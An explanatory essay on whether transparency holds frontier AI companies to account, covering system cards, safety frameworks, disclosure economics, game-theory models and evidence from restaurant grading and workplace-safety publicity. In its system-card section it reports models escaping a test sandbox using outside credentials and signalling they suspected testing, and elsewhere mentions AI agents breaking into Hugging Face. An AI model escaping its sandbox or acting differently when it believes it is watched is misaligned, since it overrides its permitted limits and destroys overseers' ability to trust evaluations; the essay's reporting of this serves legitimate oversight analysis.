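# Transparency as a way of holding AI companies to account: public scrutiny, customers and government testing

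## What it means to hold an AI company to account by watching it

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, which policy writers call frontier developers, know far more than anyone else about what their models can do, how the testing went and what has gone wrong since release. Many people who propose ways to govern AI start from this gap and ask first for transparency, meaning that a company makes information about its models, tests, incidents and decisions available to outsiders. They hope a company will behave better when it knows that governments, customers and the public can see what it does.

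Put like that, it sounds like a single claim. It is really four, and each can fail while the others hold:

- Information about the company's conduct gets out.
- Someone outside the company, a watcher, understands the information well enough to judge it.
- The watcher, or somebody the watcher can alert, is able to impose a cost on the company.
- The company expects this and changes its conduct in advance.

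AI companies sometimes publish safety information late or not at all. In 2025 Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety document, as Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts. A publishing rule could fix that, but as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, developers can disclose only what they know, and they do not fully understand the risks of what they build.

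AI companies' safety documents are often harder to understand than to obtain. The one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, is 319 pages long. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has reviewed many such documents, admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he skips parts of documents this long. Plainer writing would not always help. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who read OpenAI's biological-risk tests for its model o1-preview and could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and who doubted that OpenAI could tell. Intermediaries have started to help readers. Free Systems' *Model Cards* project turns the documents into trading cards, so that a reader can compare models and spot what a company left out.

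A reader who spots a flaw can write about it, but cannot fine the company or take its model off the market. Someone must have that power, or at least the power to put pressure on the company. The company must also expect the consequences, because a penalty it didn't foresee can't have prevented anything. Formal models of inspection and reputation address how likely and how large those consequences must be.

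### Accountability needs more than publication

People use the word "accountability" for nearly anything good that an organisation does. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted a test for whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable, so he defined the word more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had public bodies in mind, but the actor can also be an AI company.

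Now suppose that such a company publishes a long safety document on its website. There is an actor and some explanation, but most of the other elements of accountability are missing. The document is addressed to no particular forum, the company was not obliged to publish it, no reader can insist on an answer, and an unfavourable judgement may have no consequences. Bovens therefore does not treat transparency as a form of accountability. Openness gives a forum the facts it needs but does not guarantee that any forum will examine them.

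Two details of the definition matter for AI companies. First, Bovens holds that being held to account differs from merely handing over information because a sanction is possible, even if nobody ever imposes one. He counts informal penalties, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, alongside fines and court orders. Second, the forum does not have to impose the sanction itself. An ombudsman or an audit office can expose waste without being able to correct it, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. A testing body with no power to block a model could work in the same way, provided that another body has that power and uses it.

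Bovens also describes the last link of the chain, in which many actors foresee a forum's bad verdict and adjust their policies before it arrives. He asserts this without testing it, but one of his footnotes describes a relevant case. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that parents moved their children or complained because of the reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt that they had to account for themselves in public. The heads explained themselves more, but that is different from running their schools better.

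### Who is watching

Organisations usually answer to several forums at once, each with its own idea of good conduct. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. For an AI company, the main forums are the public and press, customers, and governments.

The public, the press, researchers and civil society groups learn about an AI company from what it publishes, what its employees reveal and what users notice in its product. Bommasani and colleagues would make most disclosures public because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a technology's harms. These groups put pressure on companies mainly through bad publicity, which also reaches investors. Their weakness is a lack of expertise. Aula and Erkkilä (2024) observe in *AI and transparency* that disclosures about AI often lack a critical audience that could use them to mount a challenge, because most citizens have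 neither the knowledge nor the resources. Partial openness can make matters worse if it gives users a false sense of security.

Customers see the product every day and can stop paying for it, but they see some parts of it much better than others. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it said that the model's safeguards (filters that block risky requests in cybersecurity and biology) interrupted users about 55% less often than the previous version's and were just as robust (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Customers can notice the drop in interruptions within a week, but they have almost no way to check the robustness, and a failure would mostly hurt other people. Many users also don't know whose model they are using, because it is built into another company's application.

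Governments can see things that a company would never publish. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release, as did two other outside groups, METR and Frontier Design. Governments also have the heaviest sanctions, because they can legislate, fine, sue or refuse to buy. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over 80 incidents in which the company had allegedly lost control of its systems. Governments do not always use these powers to make AI safer. Earlier in 2026 the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments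 Alone* reports that some commentators saw this as political retaliation. Such treatment teaches a company to fear the government but does not necessarily lead it to test its models more carefully.

### What the companies publish

Most of what outsiders know comes from three types of document. A **system card**, or model card, accompanies a new model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. A current example is the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model. Mythos has looser safeguards and goes to approved organisations. The card summarises how Anthropic trained the model, then reports tests for dangerous capabilities, behavioural tests and an assessment of the model's welfare.

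The card describes its behavioural tests in detail. Anthropic placed the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. That looks like a large improvement. However, the new models also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic concedes in the card that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, which gives readers a reason to discount the improvement.

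Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* shows what a competent watcher can do with such a card. He accepted Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached its next threshold for biological risk, but complained that nobody outside the company knew what result would have counted as reaching it. He rejected outright Anthropic's decision that the model did not cross a threshold called Autonomy Threat Model 2, which depended on whether using the model inside the company speeds up its work. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate concerned a different, internal model, so it does not settle the matter, although Mowshowitz considers the two models close in ability. He had the information he needed to reach a verdict and understood it, but Anthropic was not obliged to reply.

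System cards can also change after publication. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later. Among other changes, the revision added a caveat that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

A **safety framework** is a standing policy that names the dangerous capabilities a company tests for, sets thresholds, and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the thresholds that Mowshowitz disputes belong to it. Frameworks matter to watchers because they replace vague good intentions with commitments that a company can be caught breaking. But a company can rewrite its own framework. From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic's policy contained a pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safety measures in place.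 In February 2026, as Just Security describes, Anthropic almost entirely removed that pledge from the new version.

An **incident report** describes what the system did, whom it affected, what caused the incident and what the company has changed since. Bommasani and colleagues want organised systems for collecting such reports because they think even perfect safety policies would not prevent every serious harm. Here too, the company's own account may be hard to verify. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later wrote that, judging by retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. That may well be right, but checking it would require access to those safeguards and the tests.

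### What transparency is supposed to be for

Few people in this debate oppose transparency. They disagree about what has to come with it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, which led to the California Report. In it, Bommasani and colleagues call transparency the necessary foundation of accountability, but say that it is often insufficient without a way to verify what companies disclose. They call the combination "trust but verify". Companies would publish how they acquire training data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test models before release and how people use the models afterwards. Outside evaluators would check the claims, with legal protection for good-faith research, and employees who report wrongdoing would be protected from retaliation. Some information would go only to a government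 agency or an approved auditor.

The paper draws its main historical argument from tobacco. Cigarette companies had their own research confirming that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. A one-line warning label arrived in 1966, after the companies had lobbied against anything stronger. Despite this limited disclosure, the public still did not know what the manufacturers knew. The paper also predicts that verified disclosure would set off a "race to the top", since a company with poor practices would stand out. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not measure it and acknowledges that the effects of transparency are diffuse and hard to measure.

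Companies have tended to like transparency as a first step. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023 IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, endorsed disclosure of training data and of how models perform, and the committee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, proposed to "start with transparency". Advocates outside the companies make a similar case for it. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of a think tank on AI policy, told Transformer that a disclosure rule asks companies for what outsiders need to judge whether they are telling the truth, without telling them what they have to do. The article describes disclosure as much lighter-touch than actual regulation and counts this in its favour. Some companies have since moved beyond publishing documents. By December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set out five elements he wanted in AI legislation, and OpenAI was letting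 in some form of embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with long-term access inside the company, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*.

The political scientist Elizabeth Meehan is wary of how little disclosure laws demand. In *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, written the day after the Senate hearing, Meehan (2023) called these laws a "win-win" for governments, which can be seen to act with a light touch while leaving the public and the market to punish bad conduct. The public is badly equipped to do this because people often do not know what information they want, cannot interpret what they get, and face disclosures so long that the important parts get lost. Large firms may also gain, since smaller rivals struggle to afford the paperwork. Meehan proposes a funded agency that commissions independent audits and can impose serious fines on companies and their leaders.

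Meehan and the California Report disagree less than this suggests, since both want someone independent to check companies' claims. They differ over the consequences for the company. The California Report declines to argue for or against any particular law, and relies on scrutiny, competition and the threat of litigation to make disclosure effective. Meehan does not believe those forces will emerge unless the state organises them. Just Security offers another option, an oversight body independent of both companies and governments whose decisions would bind the company. Which of them is right is an empirical question about how companies respond when outsiders can see what they do but no regulator is ready to fine them.

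### Three effects that are easy to confuse

"Transparency works" can mean at least three things: the company publishes more (a **disclosure effect**), it acts differently, for instance by testing for longer or delaying a release (a **conduct effect**), or fewer people come to harm (an **outcome effect**).

An example from social media shows how far disclosure can be from a change in conduct or outcomes. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, required X to report how many content moderators it employed for each language. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues note in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) that X had more than 2,000 moderators who were primary speakers of English and at most two for Dutch, Polish, Italian and several other languages. Publishing those numbers was a disclosure effect. If X had then hired more Dutch speakers, that would have been a conduct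 effect, and a fall in the abuse that Dutch users suffer would have been an outcome effect. The figures alone are evidence only of the disclosure effect.

The effects also don't have to occur in that order. A government tester might find a flaw in private and the company might fix it, so its conduct would change without any public disclosure. Each finding below is therefore evidence only for the effect that was measured.

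## Why being watched should change a company's behaviour, and when it should not

Suppose an AI company is about to release a model and is thinking of skipping two weeks of safety tests. Skipping them would save $20 million, mostly because the product would go on sale earlier. If outsiders found out, the company would lose $100 million through lost sales, legal fees and bad publicity. A company that cares only about money will compare the saving with the loss it expects, which is the loss from exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure. It cuts the corner when

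*G* > *p* × *L*

where *G* is the gain from cutting the corner, *p* is the chance that somebody exposes it, and *L* is the loss if they do.

Suppose tests cost a company $20 million, and it would lose $100 million if it were exposed for skipping them. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $10 million, so the company skips the tests. With a 50% chance, the expected loss is $50 million, so it runs them. The break-even point is 20%. The company runs the tests in the second case because it is more likely to get caught, not because it is more virtuous. The simplest argument for transparency is that it raises this likelihood.

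Now suppose that customers read about the skipped tests and keep paying, so exposure costs the company only $10 million in legal fees. It will skip the tests even if exposure is certain, because $10 million is less than the $20 million it saves by skipping them. More transparency cannot help, since *p* is already as high as it can go. Somebody would have to make exposure more expensive, for instance by fining the company.

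Real cases are harder than this one for two reasons. First, the company acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be near zero if its executives have skipped tests before without anyone noticing. Second, a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so one worth $1 billion that risks causing $50 billion of harm has a financial reason to worry about only the first billion.

The loss may also fall on a different company from the one that could have prevented the harm. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, only the agency's reputation suffers. The developer still has some reason to make the model safer, because the agencies will pay more for a safer one. But it receives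 only part of the benefit, so it may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. Tsoy considers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

### Why silence should look bad

A company could try to keep the chance of exposure low by publishing nothing. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why this should fail, an argument known as unravelling.

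Imagine four AI companies called Aster, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. The same test measures how many of 100 attacks each company's safeguards stop. Aster's stop 90, Birch's 70, Cedar's 50 and Dogwood's 30. Customers know that these are the four scores but not which company has which, and they will pay more for a higher score. Publishing a score is free, and no company can lie about its score.

If all four companies stay silent, customers treat each of them as average, with a score of 60. Aster and Birch score higher than that, so they publish. Customers can now work out that the two silent companies have scores of 50 and 30, and they treat each as a 40. Cedar scores higher than that, so it publishes too. Dogwood, the only company still silent, has nothing to gain from publishing, but customers now know its score anyway.

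If this argument were right about real markets, nobody would need a disclosure law, because customers would read silence as bad news and all but the worst companies would publish voluntarily. But unravelling by itself produces only a disclosure effect and doesn't improve any company's safeguards. For a conduct effect, Dogwood would also have to expect the extra sales from a score of 50 to cover the cost of reaching it.

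*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, reports that sellers often stay silent in practice. The example depends on several assumptions, which are worth relaxing one at a time.

**Nobody can lie.** If customers cannot check the scores, Dogwood can claim a 90 as easily as Aster can, so customers have no reason to believe either company and Aster gains nothing by telling the truth. This is why Dranove and Jin count a seller's statements as disclosure only if someone independent can verify them, and treat the rest as marketing. Many statements in AI companies' safety documents fail this test because outsiders have no access to the model version or the questions the company used.

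**The argument assumes that publishing is free.** Suppose instead that it costs a company as much as losing 15 points. The cost might be a fee to an outside tester, or the harm from revealing something useful to rivals or attackers. Aster still publishes. So does Birch, because once Aster has left the silent group, customers would treat a silent Birch as a 50. Cedar stays silent, because it would gain only ten points by separating itself from Dogwood. Hotz and Xiao (2006) found a less obvious reason for silence. When products have several qualities and customers want different things, better information can make customers more willing to switch, which pushes firms into a price war. Under some patterns of customer preferences, even the maker of a good product may therefore prefer to say nothing, although disclosure itself is free.

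**Customers notice silence.** The argument assumes that customers will ask themselves why a document is missing, which is a lot to expect of someone choosing a chatbot. If they keep treating every silent company as a 60, Cedar and Dogwood both do better by keeping quiet.

**Everyone agrees on the measure.** If there are twenty tests of safeguards, each company can publish its five best results. All four companies then look open, and a company that omits a particular test might simply prefer another one. Dranove and Jin list standardised, comparable results among the features that distinguish disclosure from other ways of assuring quality. The companies' safety frameworks are far from standardised, since each developer sets its own thresholds.

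**The argument assumes that every company knows its own score.** Suppose there is a fifth company, Elm, which never ran the test and whose score customers would guess to be 60. Dogwood can now stay silent, because customers cannot tell whether a silent company has bad results or none. They treat each silent company as a 45, which is higher than Dogwood's real score. Ronald Dye worked out the general form of this exception in 1985. AI developers can easily be in Elm's position, because they do not fully understand their own models' risks. They also have a reason not to run tests, since the results could embarrass them.

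A law that makes every company publish the results of the same verified test deals with most of these problems, but it does not make customers care about the results.

### From information to a decision

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studied eighteen disclosure policies in the United States and elsewhere and concluded that such policies are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive. The information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. The book describes a successful policy as an "action cycle", in which users take in new information and change what they do, and the company then notices the change and alters its own conduct to compete. Both steps have to become routine, so that people use the information in decisions they were already making.

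Suppose a hospital is choosing an AI system to summarise patients' records, and a regulator has required developers to publish how often their systems invent a diagnosis. For the first half of the cycle to work, the hospital's purchasing officer must see the figure before the hospital signs the contract, in a form that lets them compare bidders. The officer must also have the authority to reject a cheaper system because of it. The officer will probably miss a figure on page 200 of a system card, but might see one on the standard bidding form.

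Then the company has to respond. Its sales staff must learn that they lost the contract because of invented diagnoses, not price, and they must tell someone who can assign engineers to the problem. If hospitals make up 1% of the company's revenue, it may decide the problem isn't worth fixing. The company may also find it easier to change how it counts invented diagnoses than to prevent them. Fung and colleagues therefore say a disclosure policy must keep ahead of companies' efforts to find loopholes.

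The action cycle describes how customers come to impose the loss, *L*, in the deterrence inequality. If any step of the cycle fails, the company loses nothing, even though customers have the information.

### Games with developers, users, regulators and the media

The argument so far has assumed that the watchers are reliable. But real regulators save money by not inspecting, and journalists save time by not checking. Several groups of researchers have modelled this using evolutionary game theory, in which simulated players copy peers who are doing better. The method does not assume that the players are well informed or fully rational.

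Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model three populations. In each round, one user, one developer and one regulator meet. The payoffs in the main simulations, in arbitrary units, are:

| Player | Choice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| User | Adopt the AI system or not | Gains 4 from a safe system; gains less, or loses, from an unsafe one |
| Developer | Follow the safety rules or not | Gains 4 if the user adopts; following the rules costs 0.5; a penalty costs 1.5 |
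| Regulator | Enforce the rules or not | Gains 4 in funding if the user adopts; enforcing costs 0.5, or 5 in a harder version; imposing a penalty costs another 0.5 |

Developers do better by following the rules when the cost of safety is less than the penalty multiplied by the share of users who adopt and the share of regulators who enforce. This is the deterrence inequality again, with the cost of safety as the gain from cutting a corner. With the numbers in the table, the product of the two shares must exceed one third, so even if every user adopts, more than a third of regulators must enforce the rules.

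Unfortunately, in the basic version none of them will. A regulator receives the same funding whether or not it enforces the rules, so enforcement only adds to its costs. Regulators who skip it do better, and others copy them. Raising the penalty for developers makes no difference when nobody imposes it. Users still adopt unsafe AI if it is slightly useful to them, and developers ignore the rules. If unsafe AI harms users on balance, they stop adopting AI altogether.

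Alalawi and colleagues test two fixes. The first is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. This can work for a while, but once most developers behave safely there are few left to catch, so regulators stop enforcing and unsafe development returns. The second is to let users see each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only where the regulator has a good one. A regulator that stops enforcing then saves 0.5 in enforcement costs but loses 4 in funding, so it has a reason to keep enforcing even when every developer is behaving well. In the harder version, where enforcement costs 5, the funding no longer covers it and the second fix fails to secure safe development.

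The second repair leaves open how users learn which regulators are good. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth population of journalists and other commentators, who can either investigate or guess. They gain reputation when they are right and lose it when they are wrong. Investigating is worthwhile only if its cost is less than the sum of the gain and the loss, multiplied by the chance that a guess would be wrong and by the share of users who listen. If every user listens and a guess is wrong half the time, the gain and loss must add up to more than 1 for an investigation that costs 0.5, and more than 10 for one that costs 5. When commentators have too little reputation at stake, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development increases.

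The effect of good reporting depends on its subject. When commentators investigate developers, developers behave safely even without effective regulators, so regulators stop enforcing the rules. Investigating regulators gives them a reason to enforce. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that the cost of investigating is decisive, and they recommend transparency about developers and regulators as well as AI systems.

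*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models AI development without a regulator. Users can trust every developer, trust none, follow a free outlet that guesses, or pay for a good outlet that judges developers correctly 90% of the time. A developer gains 0.4 when a user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs it 0.1. Developers then do better by making their products safe only if more than about 31% of users follow the good outlet. If that outlet were right only 60% of the time, they would do better by leaving their products unsafe even if every user followed it.

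This produces a cycle of vigilance and neglect. When many users follow the good outlet, developers make safe products. Paying for information then seems a waste, so users begin to trust every developer. Unsafe developers exploit them until the good outlet is worth paying for again. Some populations never recover. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried 1,172,286 starting mixtures of players, and 38.6% of them ended with every developer unsafe and every user refusing to adopt. In one pair of runs, a population that started with 50% safe developers kept cycling, while one that started with 45% collapsed into this state. In a second type of simulation, which used small populations whose members occasionally try something new at random, the populations regularly escaped from it.

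*Trust or Check? (2026)* studies the same temptation using a repeated game between users and developers. It defines trust as checking an AI system less often. Checking less is sensible while a product is good, but it also makes it profitable for the developer to let the product get worse. The paper warns that the incentives on both sides can let AI companies shift increasing risks onto their users.

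The models are good for testing whether an argument's conclusion follows from its assumptions. Alalawi and colleagues show, for instance, that heavy fines do not necessarily make developers behave if regulators gain nothing by imposing them. The models also identify quantities worth measuring, such as the cost of an investigation and the share of users who take notice of it.

No one measured the 0.5 that safety costs or the 1.5 that a penalty costs, so the 31% and the 38.6% describe the simulations, not the AI industry. Alalawi and colleagues simulate 100 developers who imitate each other and 100 regulators who imitate each other, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and most countries have one relevant regulator, if any. Their model also leaves out most of the race between companies, which could raise the gain from cutting corners. The media model counts only harm to the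 person using the product. Customers have much less reason to pay for information about risks that fall on strangers, so the model probably overstates how much the media helps with the worst risks.

Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the four roles, using GPT-4o in some runs and Mistral Large in others. The models playing commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough, as the theory predicts. But those playing regulators mostly failed to enforce even when commentators were watching them, which the theory does not predict. Each run was a single round in which the model received a list of payoffs and chose option A or B. The results are interesting as a study of language models, but they are weak evidence about what a government agency would do.

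### Arguments that watching fails or backfires

In these models, a watcher who pays for good information learns whether a product is safe. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, dispute this. They observe that people often equate seeing inside a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it, and argue that transparency is not enough for either. If an AI company published every number inside its model, nobody could tell from reading them whether the model would help someone build a weapon. Working that out would not in itself give a reader any power over the company.

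A watcher need not understand a model to judge the company that made it. A journalist or a judge can understand ordinary facts about an organisation, such as whether it ran the tests it promised, how long it gave the testers and who overruled them. Outsiders can also test how a model behaves without knowing why it behaves that way. This answers part of the objection, but it does not help where nobody, inside the company or out, has a test that reveals the danger, and it does not create a penalty where none exists.

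Another worry is that companies will shift effort to whatever outsiders measure. Suppose a company has ten safety engineers, and the public sees only how often its model refuses a fixed list of harmful requests. Work on the list raises the published score, but outsiders can't see the benefit of work on long conversations, in which a user gradually persuades the model to comply. The company therefore moves all ten engineers to the list, and its score rises from 90 to 99. Its behaviour has changed, but its model may have become more dangerous. Dranove and Jin identify cases in other markets where sellers used private information to raise their ratings at their customers' expense.

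Testers can respond by keeping their questions secret, changing them often and inventing their own attacks. That helps, but the unravelling argument depends on customers being able to compare companies, which they can do only if all the companies take the same test, and a test that stays the same for years is the easiest to game. A reasonable compromise is to keep the subjects fixed and vary the questions, though companies will still know which subjects are never tested.

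The last argument is that public scrutiny can penalise companies for being honest about their faults. Suppose Aster tests its model thoroughly, finds ten serious faults, fixes them and publishes all ten. Birch tests half-heartedly, finds two and publishes those. If the bad publicity from each published fault costs a company $5 million, Aster loses $50 million and Birch loses $10 million, although Aster's model is probably safer. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because journalists can only write about the faults they hear of. The next year, Aster may describe its faults more vaguely or look less hard for them, which is worse because nobody then knows about the faults it misses.

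A company can look worse for being candid. Anthropic's sandbox results for Mythos 5.2, for example, would have made a better headline if the company had not disclosed that the model suspected it was being tested.

A company can still benefit from admitting a fault if hiding it would cost more. Suppose a fault costs $5 million if the company admits it and $40 million if outsiders uncover it. If the chance of discovery is 25%, hiding the fault has an expected cost of $10 million, so the company does better to admit it. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $4 million, so the company does better to hide it. Outsiders therefore need to go easier on companies that report their own faults, and someone independent has to look for the faults that companies don't report. Neither measure deals with a company that avoids looking for faults, so someone must also require a minimum amount of testing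 or do the testing themselves. Confidential reports to a government would reduce the bad publicity, but the public and customers would not see them.

### When watching should work

If these arguments are right, being watched should change a company's conduct under conditions that researchers can check:

- The company's own staff expect that outsiders would discover a skipped test or a broken promise, and their estimate rises when scrutiny increases.
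- Companies that others have caught lost more in fines, sales or investment than they saved.
- Someone independent can repeat the company's tests and obtain similar results.
- Buyers, regulators or investors have the information when they make a decision, and some of them decide differently because of it.
- The watchers keep checking after a long period without scandals.
- Safety improves on tests that the company did not know about in advance, as well as on the published ones.
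- Companies that admit a fault suffer less than companies that hid a similar one.

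## What disclosure did in other industries

AI companies have published safety documents for only a few years, but governments have made restaurants, water suppliers, mines and hospitals disclose their records for decades. Some of these rules started on a known date or covered only some firms, so economists can compare firms that had to disclose with similar firms that did not. They call this a natural experiment because it uses a change made for reasons unrelated to the study. The best-known of these studies looked at restaurants in Los Angeles, but its best-known finding has not held up well.

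### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to film dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display their hygiene results, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. County inspectors had scored restaurants out of 100 for years, but customers had not seen the scores. Now a card in the window showed an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and the score itself for anything below 70.

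Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined the inspection records with confidential sales-tax data and hospital admissions. Where restaurants had to display the card, the average score rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Customers responded too, so the first half of the action cycle worked. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A raised revenue by 5.7%, which was worth nearly $15,000 a year to the average restaurant. A B raised it by about 0.7%, and a C lowered it by about 1%.

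Some of the county's 88 cities were slow to adopt the rule. Restaurants there received a card but did not have to display it, and their inspection scores still rose by 3.25 points. Jin and Leslie are reluctant to treat this as evidence of unravelling, in which firms disclose before anyone forces them to, because the restaurants may have been preparing for a compulsory rule that most cities soon adopted. The revenue figures also fit unravelling badly. Where display was voluntary, revenue gains were not detectably smaller for restaurants with a B or C than for those with an A. Jin and Leslie suspect that customers took a missing card to mean that the inspector had not yet visited.

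Hygiene scores can rise because kitchens are cleaner or because inspectors are more lenient. After the grade cards were introduced, many restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie think the most likely reason is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. To find out whether kitchens had also become cleaner, they looked at hospital admissions. They estimated that compulsory cards cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, using the rest of California and other digestive disorders as comparisons. They calculated that customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so the restaurants themselves must have improved.

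If that is right, a cheap grade card changed what restaurants did and kept people out of hospital. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from Seattle to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates it identified. *Full Disclosure*, the book that describes the action cycle, also uses Los Angeles as its model case.

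### The eggs

Ho and colleagues planned to use foodborne illness as the main outcome in their own trial of restaurant grading, near Seattle. But hospital admissions fluctuated so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect, and they wondered why a fall had been so visible in Los Angeles. They reproduced Jin and Leslie's original estimate, which used hospital records for 1995 to 1999. They then extended the records to cover 1983 to 2009 (except for 1988) and added the illness reports that Californian doctors and laboratories must file by law.

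The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history hit Southern California in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch. The outbreak was fading when Los Angeles introduced grade cards. In neighboring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, the rate of reported salmonella fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

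Ho and colleagues then ran the original analysis on the rest of Southern California, as though those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. None had, but the analysis still showed an effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles. They also found that the statistical model wrongly treated foodborne illness and other digestive disorders as following the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. When they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours, the estimated effect of compulsory grading was zero.

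In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They conceded that the fall was clear only in comparison with the centre and north of the state, and was insignificant in comparison with the rest of the south. They suggested this might be because the Los Angeles rule also improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, for example if restaurant chains cleaned up all their branches. But the eggs are the better explanation, because Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found none, and a rule that started in 1998 cannot explain a decline that began several years earlier.

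However, it remains unknown whether the cards prevented illness, because the estimate of zero is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. Los Angeles County had only 309 to 431 of these hospital admissions a year, and one outbreak can distort a total that small. In the working-paper version, Ho and colleagues say that the improved designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

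The dispute also makes it less certain that disclosure changed how restaurants behaved, although Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue. The hospital data were an important part of the evidence that kitchens had become cleaner. Without them, it is harder to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from lenient inspectors. Ho's earlier research, which the Transparency Policy Project mentions, had found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

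The finding about customers has held up better. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to others. When Yelp added an alert to the pages of the worst restaurants, intentions fell by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to receive another. The alert used the same low-score threshold as before, so much of its effect must have come from making low scores harder to miss.

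### Naming dangerous workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers who break safety rules. In 2016 OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they covered. In May 2009 the agency told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever a fine reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Some regions, including the Southeast, already had such a rule. In April 2009, for example, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 and immediately issued a press release describing the plant's missing guardrails and improper wiring. The town's newspaper ran the story the same day.

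In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the threshold to measure the effect of this publicity. A factory fined $39,000 and one fined $41,000 are probably about equally dangerous, but the second is much more likely to end up in the newspaper. If safety later improves more around the second factory, the publicity is the likely reason. The comparison would fail if employers could arrange to be fined just under the threshold, but OSHA had not publicly announced the threshold, and fines did not bunch on either side of it.

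Johnson was mainly interested in the factories' neighbours. OSHA sent its press releases to local newspapers and trade publications, so managers nearby and in the same industry were the most likely to read them. A 2017 draft of Johnson's paper estimates the effect on workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. Regional offices followed the rule loosely, so a fine above the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. Neighbours of factories fined just above the threshold had 0.45 fewer violations at later inspections than neighbours of factories fined just below it. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of an actual press release, which is about 1.7 fewer violations, a 73% fall from the comparison group's average of 2.4.

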